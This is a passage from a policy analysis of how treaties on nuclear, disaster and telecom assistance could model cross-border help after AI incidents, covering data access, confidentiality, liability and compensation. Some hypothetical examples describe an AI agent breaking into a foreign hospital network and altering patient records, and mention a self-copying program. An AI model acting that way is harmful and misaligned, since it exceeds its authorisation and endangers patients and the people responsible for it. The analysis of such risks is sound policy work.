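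Immunity on the nuclear model would protect an analyst from the affected state's courts. But an analyst in Sydney who follows an intruder from a Kenyan hospital's network onto a server in Ireland would still be subject to Irish law. Ireland would resemble a transit country, with no emergency of its own. Members could promise to answer requests for access to such servers within hours, and not to prosecute accepted helpers who mistakenly access one without permission.

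Sharing trade secrets requires little new law. A developer can show its own secrets to anyone, although it may lose legal protection for them unless it takes reasonable steps to guard them. A signed confidentiality agreement is normally enough. Its logs may also contain customers' secrets, such as unpublished code, which the developer has promised not to share. It could add an exception for emergencies to its standard terms.

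No contract can authorise the release of classified material. Allies exchange it under security agreements, which typically require the receiver to guard it as carefully as the sender does and to ask before passing it on. Clearing an analyst can take months, so each AI institute would need a few people whose clearances its partners already recognised. The United States and China are very unlikely to sign such an agreement with each other. If an incident involved both, they would have to exchange unclassified summaries, which might be enough to identify a faulty model version but not to explain a theft.

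Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would abandon the rule. If a similar rule returned, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to a foreign institute that wanted to reproduce a fault. The institute could avoid the need for a licence by testing the model on the developer's own servers.

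The Wassenaar Arrangement offers a good precedent for an exemption. About 40 states use it to coordinate their export controls, and in 2013 they began to control technology for hacking tools. Security researchers complained that the wording also restricted people defending networks. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to respond to cyber incidents. They could do the same for AI incidents, but each would have to write the exemption into its own law, and China is not a member.

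Helpers who repair a system can also destroy evidence that prosecutors need. For use in court, a copy saved before the repair needs a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and a record of everyone who handles it. Privacy rules may also require a company to delete records that prosecutors need. In a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, an American court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep as evidence chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI protested that this broke its privacy promises to users. National law should settle in advance whether the duty to keep records or the duty to delete them prevails, and for how long.

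Immunity could harm a prosecution too. If it protects helpers from all legal process, a court may be unable to summon the analyst who found the evidence. Assisting states can waive the immunity of their officials, and members could promise to waive it for testimony about what an analyst saw and did.

### A model clause on confidentiality

An AI agreement could copy Article 6 of the nuclear convention, which is short. Both states must protect any confidential information they receive through the assistance and use it "exclusively for the purpose of the assistance agreed upon". The assisting state must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its help.

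This would reassure a ministry that had to show foreigners its network, but the word "exclusively" causes trouble. Suppose that analysts helping Indonesia find a fault that also endangers patients in Brazil. Read strictly, the article forbids them to use what they have learned to warn Brazil. It would also keep the evidence from prosecutors. And it binds governments, although the secrets may belong to a company and the analysts may work for a nonprofit. An AI version could say:

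> Members, and anyone helping on their behalf, shall use confidential information obtained through the assistance only to contain, repair or explain the incident, or to warn others endangered by the same fault. They shall delete it within 90 days after the assistance ends, unless a court orders them to keep it as evidence. The owner of the information may complain to the coordinating body if they break this rule.

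The 90 days are an illustration. Negotiators would have to weigh a longer period, which helps investigators, against the risk of a leak.

### Logs from several countries within 24 hours

Suppose an American developer's model starts recommending dangerous drug doses in Indonesian hospitals. Indonesia asks Australia's AI institute to find the cause, and the institute needs the developer's logs within 24 hours. Its analysts must also compare the faulty answers with normal ones, so they want records from hospitals in Germany and Brazil that use the same model.

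If American law on stored communications covers the service, it bars the developer from disclosing the contents of conversations. An exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life allows disclosure only to American authorities. The developer could give the logs to an American agency, but the agency might not be able to pass them on. The German records fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts transfers to countries outside the EU but permits those necessary for important reasons of public interest recognised in EU or national law. Brazil's data protection law permits transfers that protect someone's life or follow from an international cooperation agreement.

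A treaty could help in both Germany and Brazil. Guidance from European data protection authorities accepts that an international agreement can be a sign of the required public interest, if the EU or its member states have joined it. A clause naming the response to AI incidents as such an interest would give the company's lawyers something to rely on when they must decide quickly. The company would still have to limit the data to what the analysts need.

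Under a second protocol to the cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in 2022, contact points on call around the clock would pass on emergency requests for stored data. Council of Europe (2026) describes a workshop held in Bucharest in May 2026 for officials from EU countries, including some who staff those contact points. But according to Council of Europe figures, only four of the 52 signatories had ratified the protocol by that spring, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. The treaty database Verdragenbank lists the four as Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. The United States and Germany had signed but not ratified, and Australia, Brazil and Indonesia had not signed.

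The protocol would fit this case badly even if all five countries had joined, because it serves criminal investigations and a wrong dose may not be a crime. A government that receives data also cannot freely pass it on to another state. Hungary, for example, has named its prosecutor general as the authority that must approve such transfers, so Indonesia could not simply forward Hungarian data to the Australian analysts.

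An arrangement that members had prepared beforehand could work like this:

1. Indonesia's contact point calls its American counterpart, which confirms the caller's identity and has the developer preserve the logs and the faulty version.
2. The developer extracts only the medical records that involve this model. It replaces names and patient numbers with codes and keeps the key.
3. The American authority checks the extract against the request and approves the access. Regulators in Germany and Brazil receive a notice. They can object, but the work does not wait for their permission.
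4. The Australian analysts connect to the developer's machines, where they can search the extract and run tests but cannot download it. If a patient needs a warning, they give the code to the developer, which tells that patient's hospital.
5. The connection closes on a set date, and the developer keeps a record of every search.

The second step would probably take longest, because a description of a rare illness can identify a patient even without a name. A developer that had never practised it would be unlikely to finish in a day. European guidance treats remote viewing from outside the EU as a transfer, so the German records would still need the treaty clause. If Brazil had not joined, the developer could leave out the Brazilian records. The analysts could still begin, but they would lose part of their comparison.

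### Can the safeguards prevent abuse?

Emergency powers often outlast emergencies. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, kept it for almost two years and then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. The model act limits its privileges to the relief and recovery periods, but it sets no maximum length for these periods, and the host government decides when they end. Disaster treaties let the parties stop the help. Under the nuclear convention, either side can ask to end it at any time, and the two then consult on how to finish. The Tampere Convention is firmer, since either side can end the help by written notice and both remain bound by the convention's terms afterwards.

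An AI arrangement should keep the Tampere Convention's rule and add an expiry date for access. Access could lapse after 14 days unless the affected state renewed it in writing and gave its reasons. This would add little work, since a government that still needs help can renew in minutes.

Spying is harder to prevent. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, to try to get DNA from Osama bin Laden's household. Distrust of vaccinators grew after the story came out, and in 2014 the White House promised that the agency would no longer use vaccination programmes in this way. Under disaster law, helpers must respect local law, stay out of domestic affairs and not collect sensitive information unrelated to the relief. But in an AI incident, most of the relevant information is sensitive, like the layout of a power company's network. The host therefore also needs practical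 controls, such as recording every session and having its own staff type the commands.

The government that asks for help may also misuse the data. Singapore told users of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app that it would use their data only to trace infections. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then passed a law limiting this to serious crimes. A government could exaggerate a chatbot fault to read what its critics had typed. The extract in the hospital example would reveal little to it, because the names would be missing and the developer would hold the key.

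A similar dispute surrounds the UN cybercrime convention, which states signed in Hanoi in 2025. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee it. Governments are due to consider negotiating a further protocol in January 2027, which Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees as another opportunity for Russia to pursue control over information. An AI arrangement would do better to stay outside that process and keep technical help separate from police requests, even though technical responders and investigators would sometimes want the same logs.

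The safeguards in disaster law were designed for people and equipment, which leave the country when their permission ends. They are adequate for a visiting team, and probably for analysts who can search a developer's records but not copy them. They fail once a full set of logs has gone abroad, because ending the assistance does not delete the copy. An outside auditor could check that an AI institute or a private firm had deleted the logs, but no government will let a foreign auditor inspect its intelligence agency. Members should therefore assume that any file they send to another government may stay there, and send as little as the work allows.

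## Who bears the risk and the cost

A foreign analyst can cause damage while helping, even with all the required permits. The case for mutual assistance assumes that states can agree beforehand who pays for such damage, and that helpers will then hesitate less. Someone must also pay for the help itself and for the harm done by the original incident. Assistance treaties address damage by helpers and the cost of help, but leave the original harm, usually by far the largest loss, to other treaties and national courts.

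There is some evidence that helpers hesitate without legal protection. In 2020 Argentina passed a law that let its government shield makers of COVID-19 vaccines from lawsuits, except in cases of negligence. Pfizer would not sign on those terms. The government removed the word "negligence" by decree in July 2021, and the two sides announced a contract for 20 million doses later that month. Pfizer was selling a product and had other customers, so a government helping its neighbour might be less cautious. But companies would provide much of the help after an AI incident, and they might be as cautious as Pfizer.

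### Damage done by helpers

The fullest model is Article 10 of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. It covers deaths, injuries, damage to property and damage to the environment that occur in the requesting state, or in an area under its control, while helpers are doing what it asked. Unless the states agree otherwise, the requesting state accepts four duties under paragraph 2:

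1. It will not sue the assisting state, or any person or company acting on that state's behalf.
2. It will deal with lawsuits and claims that third parties, such as injured residents, bring against them.
3. It will hold them harmless, so if a court orders a helper to pay one of these claims, the requesting state bears the cost.
4. It will compensate them if their own people are killed or hurt, or if they lose equipment other than consumables.

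These duties do not apply if the individuals who caused the damage are guilty of wilful misconduct. They would protect a technician who wipes a hospital's database by mistake, but not one who plants a back door in it.

The article also requires members to cooperate to settle claims. Victims keep any right to compensation that they have under other treaties or national law, for instance against the company that ran the reactor. The requesting state need not apply paragraph 2 to its own nationals and permanent residents, an exception that seems to be aimed at local people who work for the foreign team.

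Article 10 covers too little for AI incidents. Shutting down a computer system mostly causes lost time and income, which the article does not mention, and national laws differ on whether lost data count as property. The article's territorial limit is a more serious problem. An Australian analyst helping an Indonesian hospital might disable a server in Ireland on which a Polish clinic also depends. Indonesia has promised nothing about damage in Poland, and Poland never asked for help. The same gap appears if the United States has a developer stop a model at Indonesia's request and hospitals elsewhere lose the service. Members of an AI arrangement would have to promise one another not to sue helpers for such damage, and would need a common fund to pay for it. A developer that stopped a model on a government's orders would also need a defence against its customers' claims for breach of contract.

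### How many states opted out

A state that joins the nuclear convention can reject paragraph 2 in whole or in part, or refuse to apply it in cases of gross negligence, which is carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake. By July 2026, 127 states and four international organisations had joined. According to their declarations, 24 states have rejected paragraph 2 outright, including Canada, France, India, Ireland, Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain and Türkiye. Eight more, including China, Denmark, Italy and Pakistan, accept it except in cases of gross negligence. Together, these 32 states make up about a quarter of the member states.

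A state that opts out may lose the same protection for its own teams, because under general treaty law a reservation usually works in both directions. The United States declared that it withholds from each other member whatever protection that member withholds. A French team in Romania may have no protection because France opted out, even though Romania accepted paragraph 2 in full.

Almost none of these governments gave a reason. Iraq declared that gross negligence should not excuse the assisting party from responsibility. Saudi Arabia declared that it would apply local law. Sweden reserved the right to reclaim money from a helper who caused damage intentionally or through gross negligence. The others' most likely motive is money, since a government that accepts paragraph 2 promises to pay an unlimited sum for the mistakes of people it did not hire. Countries that have accepted that risk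 include Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which has received a good deal of nuclear help since 2022.

Under the EU Civil Protection Mechanism's 2014 rules, as Sommario describes them, the receiving state protects helpers from claims unless an individual caused the damage by wilful misconduct or gross negligence. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/704* replaced those rules in April 2025, largely to merge and simplify them, so the exception for gross negligence has probably survived.

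The EU exception suits AI better than the nuclear rule. A ministry that cannot follow what foreign engineers are doing to its network has little to rely on except their care. An engineer who cut off a server without asking whether patients depended on it, when one phone call would have settled the question, should not have full protection from liability. But any claim should be against the assisting state, not the engineer, because few people would volunteer if they could lose their homes over a mistake. Courts would also have to judge the decision by what the team knew at the time.

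### Paying for the help

Treaties differ on who pays for help. Under the 2014 EU rules, the state that asks for help pays for it unless the two sides agree otherwise, and the helping state can offer its services free or waive the bill later. Sommario contrasts this with the 1991 agreement that set up the Caribbean's disaster agency, under which the helping state pays. Southeast Asian and Andean states have set up regional funds.

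Under Article 7 of the nuclear convention, states settle who pays case by case. When deciding whether to help for free, the assisting state must consider the nature of the accident, where it began, and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If it does charge, the requesting state must reimburse it promptly, although the assisting state can postpone or cancel the debt. The United States has declared that it may ask for reimbursement unless it says otherwise. Under the Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications, helpers can also insist on payment, but they must put the terms in writing before the help begins.

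Having the requester pay would work badly when many countries have the same problem. Suppose thirty countries use a faulty medical model and finding the cause costs $600,000, an invented figure. The first government to ask for help would pay the whole sum and the other 29 would get the answer free, so each would have a reason to wait while the fault went on harming patients. If the helper paid, governments would not have that reason to wait, but the few countries with strong AI institutes would pay repeatedly. A small annual contribution from every member would cover such investigations, and this one would cost each of the thirty countries $20,000.

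For help that serves only one country, the nuclear convention's approach is better, with one change. The convention makes the accident's place of origin a reason to consider free help, but an AI arrangement should require the source state to help for free, at least with tasks inside its borders such as preserving logs and checking a company's search of them. Other helpers could list their rates in the register of available teams, as Tampere's rule on written terms suggests, so that a health ministry would not have to negotiate a price during an emergency.

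### Who compensates the victims of the original event

After Chernobyl, farmers in western Europe had to destroy contaminated milk and vegetables. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability convention and paid them nothing. West Germany and Sweden compensated their own farmers.

The nuclear liability conventions, beginning with the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, place all liability on the operator of the nuclear plant (IAEA, 2020, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*). Victims claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. This spares them a long dispute over which company was to blame. Suppliers also do not need their own insurance, which leaves more of the insurers' limited capacity for the operator.

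Victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless, only that the accident caused their loss. All claims generally go to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened. In return, governments may cap the operator's liability and set a deadline for claims. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security.

Public money supplements what the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident. Under the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, in force since 2015, the state responsible for the plant must ensure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) are available, a sum worth about $411 million in May 2020. If that runs out, the treaty's members, including that state, contribute public funds, which would roughly match that amount if most nuclear countries joined. Members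 pay only after an accident. More than 90 per cent of the contributions come from countries with nuclear power, at a rate of 300 special drawing rights per megawatt of thermal capacity. The treaty normally reserves half of the international money for damage outside the country responsible for the plant.

These sums are small compared with the cost of a major accident. Compensation for Fukushima has passed 10 trillion yen, many times what the convention would provide. Many countries with reactors also remain outside some or all of the treaties.

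The 1997 treaties also help to settle who pays for a rescue that goes wrong. *The Compensation Convention*, a paper published by the US Department of Energy, explains that operators must pay for preventive measures "and further loss or damage caused by such measures", to the extent that national law provides. If no radiation has been released, there must be a grave and imminent threat of a release. The measures must also be reasonable, which a court judges by the size of the risk, how likely the measures were to work at the time, and the relevant scientific knowledge. If officials reasonably evacuate a town and someone dies in the evacuation, the operator can have to pay compensation.

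The United States reaches much the same result through what lawyers call economic channelling. Victims can sue a supplier as well as the operator, but the operator's insurance and the federal scheme cover whatever the supplier owes. This approach might be easier to copy for AI because governments could introduce it without rewriting their rules on who is legally at fault.

### Compensation for AI incidents

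No comparable system exists for AI, so victims depend on national law and on contracts, which often protect the supplier. After the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued, as a large airline can afford to do, but a clinic in Nairobi that lost a week of work would probably not sue an American company.

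The EU has gone furthest in shifting the cost of AI incidents to producers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim under it, so hospitals and governments cannot. The Commission's separate proposal on AI liability never became law.

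Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines what rules on cross-border AI harm could borrow from vaccine injury schemes, financial rescues and nuclear law. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can probably hold the company responsible, but nobody knows whether the American developer owes anything. Tran concludes that a workable system would probably combine four elements: liability without fault, common compensation funds, channelling of claims to a chosen party, and risk-sharing between countries. The paper deliberately does not design an institution.

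Tran is most doubtful about channelling. A nuclear operator is a large company with one site and plenty of capital. Responsibility for an AI system may be spread across the developer of the base model, a start-up that adapted it and a hospital that configured it, and the start-up may be unable to pay. Tran thinks choosing the right party could be close to impossible, which is too pessimistic for some cases. When a company runs an agent on its own servers and the agent breaks into a foreign network, as in the Medicare breach, the company is as obvious a party to hold liable as a reactor's operator. For open models that others have modified, the natural choice is the party that put the system into use, with a fund to compensate victims if that party cannot pay. Tran's objection holds for a self-copying program that nobody admits to releasing, where only a fund could compensate anyone.

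Some governments might object to paying into such a fund. Tran recalls disputes over the nuclear conventions about why a country with few or no reactors should share the cost of accidents elsewhere, and expects the same over AI. The nuclear formula partly meets this objection, since countries with reactors pay nearly everything. An AI fund could collect most of its money based on the revenue or computing power of each member's developers. That would be fair, but the United States and China would pay the largest share, which gives them a reason to refuse.

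The Paris Declaration of November 2026, published by the Government of the Netherlands, contains one sentence on compensation. In it, the signatories recognise the need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm across borders. The stated aims are to protect those affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. The declaration does not create a fund, promise to pay victims or mention damage caused by helpers. Still, nine governments have accepted that the question needs a legal answer, and companies that want predictable risks have a reason to support one.

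### A shutdown that does harm

This hypothetical example involves all three kinds of loss. An American company's agent breaks into the network of a state-owned hospital group in Indonesia and begins altering patients' records. Indonesia asks Australia for help. Unable to isolate the agent, the Australian team shuts down the whole network for two days.

- The agent has done $20 million of damage by the time it stops.
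- The shutdown does another $10 million of damage: $7 million in injuries to patients whose treatment came late and $3 million in ruined equipment.
- The team's work costs $1 million.
- Without the shutdown, the agent would probably have done a further $60 million of damage.

| Rules applied | Patients' injuries from the shutdown, $7m | Hospital equipment, $3m | Team's work, $1m | Agent's damage, $20m |
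|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Courts decide, and Australia may claim immunity | Courts decide | Whatever the two states agree | National law |
| Nuclear assistance convention | Indonesia | Indonesia | Indonesia or Australia, as agreed | National law |
| EU rules of 2014, ordinary mistake | Indonesia | Indonesia | Indonesia, unless Australia waives the bill | National law |
| EU rules of 2014, gross negligence | The team members at fault | The team members at fault | Indonesia, unless Australia waives the bill | National law |
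| Nuclear liability conventions | The company | The company | The company | The company |

Under the Caribbean agreement's rule on costs, Australia would pay the $1 million for its team. If Indonesia had opted out of Article 10, as France has, the first row would again describe Australia's position.

Under the nuclear liability conventions, the company pays the whole $31 million, because a shutdown that costs $10 million and prevents $60 million of damage is a reasonable preventive measure. If the law capped its liability at $25 million, public funds would have to provide the other $6 million. If a court found that the team could easily have disconnected a single server instead, the shutdown would not be a reasonable measure, and the company would owe only the $20 million of damage that its agent caused. The remaining $11 million would fall under whichever rules the two states had chosen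 for damage by helpers and for the cost of help.

An AI arrangement could combine the second and last rows. Indonesia would pay its patients at once, so they would not have to sue anyone abroad. It would not sue Australia, but would then recover the money from the company whose agent broke in. The nuclear assistance convention does not prevent such recovery.

### Victims of careless helpers

A clause that protects helpers from liability may leave the people they harm without compensation. In October 2010, nine months after an earthquake devastated Haiti, UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera into the country through poor sanitation at their camp. Nearly 10,000 people died. The UN had agreed with Haiti to set up a claims commission but never did. In 2013 it refused the victims' claims, and American courts upheld its immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 and sought $400 million for a response,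 but raised only a small part of that.

Article 10 is better than this because it names a government that must deal with the claims, but it does not give victims a right to be paid. If Indonesian law made it hard to sue the state, the injured patients could lose even though Indonesia had kept its promise to Australia. Letting them sue the Australian team instead would not help much, since Australia could claim immunity. It might also discourage governments from sending teams in future.

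An AI arrangement should require the requesting state to compensate, within a fixed time, anyone the assistance harms, whether or not anyone was careless. The scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for COVID-19 vaccines is a precedent. People in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious side effects could claim a lump sum without proving fault, if they gave up the right to sue. A small charge on each dose funded the scheme. Tran argues that it protected people in countries with weak courts and let manufacturers deliver sooner.

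The requesting state would then be paying for other people's errors, which seems hard on a poor country that did nothing wrong. It could recover the money from whoever caused the incident. Sweden's declaration suggests an approach for cases where a helper was grossly negligent, in which the state pays the victim and then reclaims the sum from the wrongdoer. Under an AI arrangement, the requesting state could instead claim from the assisting government. If nobody else can pay, the common fund would have to.

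### The developer as helper

Article 10 protects companies that act on behalf of the assisting state. The United States could therefore send the developer's own engineers to Indonesia as official American help, and Indonesia would have to hold the company harmless for anything they broke during the repair. The company would still be responsible for the original break-in, since Article 10 covers only damage done while helping. But it would have a strong incentive to attribute the damage to the repair. If a rollback destroyed records that the agent had already altered, it would be difficult to prove which had caused the loss.

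The protection should therefore be limited to those who did not cause the incident. But in the first hours nobody may know who caused it, and a rule that left all helpers unsure whether they were protected would defeat its purpose. The arrangement could protect everyone provisionally, then withdraw the protection from a company, or from a government whose own system was at fault, once a court or an agreed investigator had found that it caused the incident. If nobody could separate damage caused by the repair from damage caused by the original fault, the company would have to pay for both.

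Developers denied protection might refuse to help. A developer already liable for the original harm would have a strong reason to help, because every hour of delay would increase the damages it owed. In the invented example, a company that stopped its agent a day earlier might save most of the $20 million. The risk of refusal is greater when the developer is not liable, as under many contracts today, because helping would then benefit only its reputation. Withholding protection from developers therefore works best when they are also liable for the original harm.

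A court could also treat a developer's offer of help as an admission of fault. The arrangement should state that such an offer is not an admission, just as a notification should not count as an admission of responsibility.

### Whether free help weakens prevention

Mutual assistance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. A government that expects free foreign help may not pay for backups, and a developer that expects governments to repair the damage may release its systems sooner.

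Free help alone probably does little to encourage governments to neglect their defences. In the example, the Australian team cost $1 million of the incident's total $31 million, so free help would have spared Indonesia only a small share of the cost of neglect. Free help also cannot restore a patient's health. The arrangement could still discourage neglect by fully reimbursing repeat requests only if the government had fixed the weakness that the last team found.

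Compensation creates a larger problem. If public funds pay for damage above a developer's liability cap, the company keeps its profits in good years while taxpayers cover its worst losses. Tran thinks this objection is stronger for AI than for vaccines, because AI companies are commercial and their products do not clearly benefit the public in the same way. A cap is defensible where no insurer would cover an unlimited risk, but it should be high and should not apply to a company that ignored known dangers. Developers should also finance most of the fund that pays for damage above the cap.

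Contributions would encourage prevention only if safer companies paid less. Under the nuclear formula, a country with well-run reactors pays as much per megawatt as one with badly run reactors. Insurers can charge by risk, and some have begun to sell cover for losses caused by AI, but they set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few so far. Until insurers have more claims data, regulators could charge more to developers that report late, keep poor logs or cannot shut down their own systems quickly.

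## Whether such agreements get used

Rules on access, cost and liability are of little use if governments ignore them in an emergency. Many states have joined some disaster treaties but rarely invoke them, even though they often help one another after disasters. Either the treaties have no effect, or they influence how states help even when no state formally invokes them.

### How many states joined, and how often they asked

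The nuclear assistance convention had 122 parties in 2020, according to an IAEA fact sheet, and 131 by July 2026. *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of the agency's annual report for 2020, shows that the agency recorded about 3,200 confirmed or suspected radiation events between 2005 and 2020 and sent roughly two dozen assistance missions, never more than three in a year. Most of the events were presumably too small to need foreign help, and the mission count excludes help that governments arranged directly with each other.

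The only mission of 2020 went to Lebanon after the explosion at Beirut's port on 4 August. Lebanon wanted to know whether the blast had released radiation. Four experts from Denmark and France and four agency staff found only natural background levels, which confirmed Lebanon's own measurements. The mission began more than a month after the explosion and was still under way on 14 September. The pandemic may explain part of the delay. The mission came soon enough to reassure the public, but far too late to have protected anyone from a radiation leak.

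Delegates from 75 countries unanimously adopted the Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications in June 1998, but it did not enter into force until January 2005. Cape Verde became the 49th state to ratify it in March 2018, according to ITU's *A Life-Saving Treaty*, and the total was still 49 in July 2022. At least one more state seems to have joined since then, because the Dutch Treaty Database's *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation* now records a reservation by Saudi Arabia, which was not among the 49. In 2022, Germany, the United States, Haiti, Nepal and Costa Rica were among the states that had signed but not ratified.

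Nobody seems to publish a count of requests under the Tampere Convention. A 2022 presentation, *Tampere Convention*, suggests why even its members may not use it. Some have passed no law to implement it and have no procedure for activating it, and customs officers have often never heard of it. According to the ITU, those officers can let equipment in only if national law tells them to. Meanwhile, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a network of relief organisations that restores communications after disasters, has run more than 40 operations since 2005.

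National laws should solve the customs officer's problem. Bookmiller counts nearly 40 countries that have drawn on the Red Cross guidelines, about a fifth of the UN's members. It is unknown how often they apply those laws. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Treaty on the Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* reports that recent reviews of disaster management found outdated legislation, unclear coordination and limited access to plans.

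A government can also use such a law to limit foreign help. Indonesia wrote rules on foreign relief in 2008. After the earthquake and tsunami at Palu in 2018, it published a list of the help it wanted and told foreign organisations to work through local partners. Some relief workers had to leave, which frustrated them. But the Red Cross guidelines keep the host state in charge, so Indonesia was using its rules much as intended.

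Governments use the EU Civil Protection Mechanism far more often. Its 37 participating states and other countries activated it about 20 times in 2019 and 66 times in 2023. In each of the three years between, they activated it more than 100 times because of the pandemic, fires and the war in Ukraine. Governments don't have to decide whether an emergency is serious enough to invoke a treaty, and many of the officials know one another from joint exercises. The main complaint is about shortages, as during the 2017 forest fires.

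| Arrangement | Members | Recorded use | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear assistance convention, 1986 | 131 parties by July 2026 | About two dozen IAEA missions, 2005–2020 | Japan did not invoke it in 2011; the Beirut mission took over a month |
| Tampere Convention, 1998 | 49 in July 2022, at least one more since | No public count | Customs officers unaware of it; no national laws or activation procedure |
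| National laws based on the 2007 guidelines | Nearly 40 countries | No public count | Outdated laws and unclear coordination in some countries |
| EU Civil Protection Mechanism, 2001 | 37 states | About 20 activations in 2019, over 100 a year in 2020–2022, 66 in 2023 | Shortages when many members need the same help |

### Fukushima

The assistance convention's largest test since Chernobyl came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake at 05:46 Universal Time and the tsunami that followed crippled Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The IAEA's emergency centre reached Japan's official contact point at 07:21 and offered help at 07:48. The next day it repeated the offer and asked the countries on its register of teams what they could provide. The IAEA (2011) lists offers from the European Commission and 22 states, including China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States.

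Japan never invoked the assistance convention after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the worst nuclear accident in 25 years. It supplied information under Article 3 of the notification convention, which covers voluntary reporting, rather than under the convention's compulsory reporting rule.

Japan still received help. The IAEA sent four teams to measure radiation between 18 March and 18 April. It also sent a joint food-safety mission with the UN's food agency and a group of reactor specialists, the first international experts to visit the plant. American aircraft mapped the contamination, American robots went into the reactor buildings, and the French company Areva helped treat the contaminated water. The IAEA says its emergency system operates whether or not anyone invokes the conventions.

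Experts whom the agency had sent to Japan, however, criticised Tokyo in their report for not using the convention, according to the AFP story *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* (2011). Japan's reasons remain unclear. It was rich, had its own nuclear engineers and could ask its closest ally for help directly. A formal request would also have made it responsible for damage done by every foreign team it accepted, since it had not opted out of the convention's liability article.

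The lack of a formal request probably delayed help very little, but it left the helpers' legal position less certain. Hundreds of American sailors who had brought relief to the coast later sued the plant's operator, claiming that radiation had made them ill. American courts dismissed the case, partly out of deference to Japan's own compensation system. Without a request, the compensation for injured helpers under Article 10 could not apply. Even with one, it might not have covered the sailors, because they were mostly helping victims of the tsunami.

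A request would also not have stopped governments from giving their citizens in Japan conflicting advice. The IAEA (2016) found that governments generally explained the differences badly, which sometimes caused confusion and concern. On 26 March, 15 days after the earthquake, the agency asked governments about their advice. The convention does not require states to agree on such advice, and an AI arrangement that copied it would have the same gap.

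### Relief in Haiti and Nepal

Earthquakes give better evidence than reactor accidents because there are more of them. Estimates of the deaths from the earthquake near Haiti's capital on 12 January 2010 range from several tens of thousands to more than 300,000. It destroyed most of the ministries and killed about 100 UN staff, including the head of the UN mission. Haiti had a disaster plan but very little law on admitting foreign relief, so officials improvised.

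Within three days the government had agreed to let the US military run the airport. Traffic rose from about a dozen flights a day to more than 100, but with no agreed rule on which aircraft should land first. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that one of its planes, carrying 12 tonnes of medical supplies, had been turned away three times. Hundreds of organisations arrived, and mostly nobody checked their doctors' qualifications. At the end of January, Haitian police arrested ten Americans from a church group who were trying to take 33 children over the border without papers. Many of the children had living parents. When ordinary customs rules returned, aid agencies reported waiting weeks or months for vehicles and supplies.

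Nepal was better prepared when an earthquake killed nearly 9,000 people there on 25 April 2015. It asked for foreign help the same day. It had signed an agreement with the UN in 2007 on moving relief goods quickly through customs, and a 2013 national framework set out each ministry's tasks. A month before the earthquake, the World Food Programme had opened a site at Kathmandu airport to store and sort relief goods, and it later estimated that the site had saved about three weeks. The health ministry registered foreign medical teams and assigned them to districts. It could classify the teams using standards that WHO had published in 2013, largely because of the experience in Haiti.

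The customs agreement worked less well than the airport site, which had staff and equipment and which people started using at once. A week after the earthquake, the UN's senior official in Nepal complained publicly that customs officers were still applying peacetime procedures while goods piled up. Nepal's finance minister answered that tents and tarpaulins were already duty-free, and that the country had been sent things it did not need, such as mayonnaise. Nepal also declined three British Chinook helicopters that had already reached India. The customs agreement was eight years old but had not changed what officers did at the counter, a weakness that users also report in the Tampere Convention.

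Comparing the two operations shows only a little about what rules achieve, because the disasters differed in other ways. Foreign rescue teams pulled more than 130 people alive from the rubble in Haiti, which had no rules, and only 16 in Nepal. Haiti's earthquake brought down concrete buildings in a crowded capital, so far more people were trapped where foreign teams could reach them. Nepal's smoother reception of medical teams was partly luck, since its ministries were still standing and India's armed forces were next door. The world had also had five years to learn from Haiti.

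A fair test of these two would compare how long similar shipments take to clear customs in countries with and without prepared rules, but nobody seems to have done one. The closest evidence is a 2015 study for UNICEF and the World Food Programme, which estimated that spending on preparedness in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan sped up relief by more than a week on average. But the study covered stockpiles and training as well as paperwork, and both agencies ask donors to fund such work.

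### Cyberattacks on Costa Rica and Albania

Two attacks in 2022 come closer to an AI incident, because the victims needed analysts and software rather than rescue teams. In April the criminal group Conti encrypted the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry, then attacked other public bodies. The country refused to pay the ransom, which the attackers raised to $20 million. Tax and customs systems were down until June, and exporters went back to using paper. On 31 May a second group attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals.

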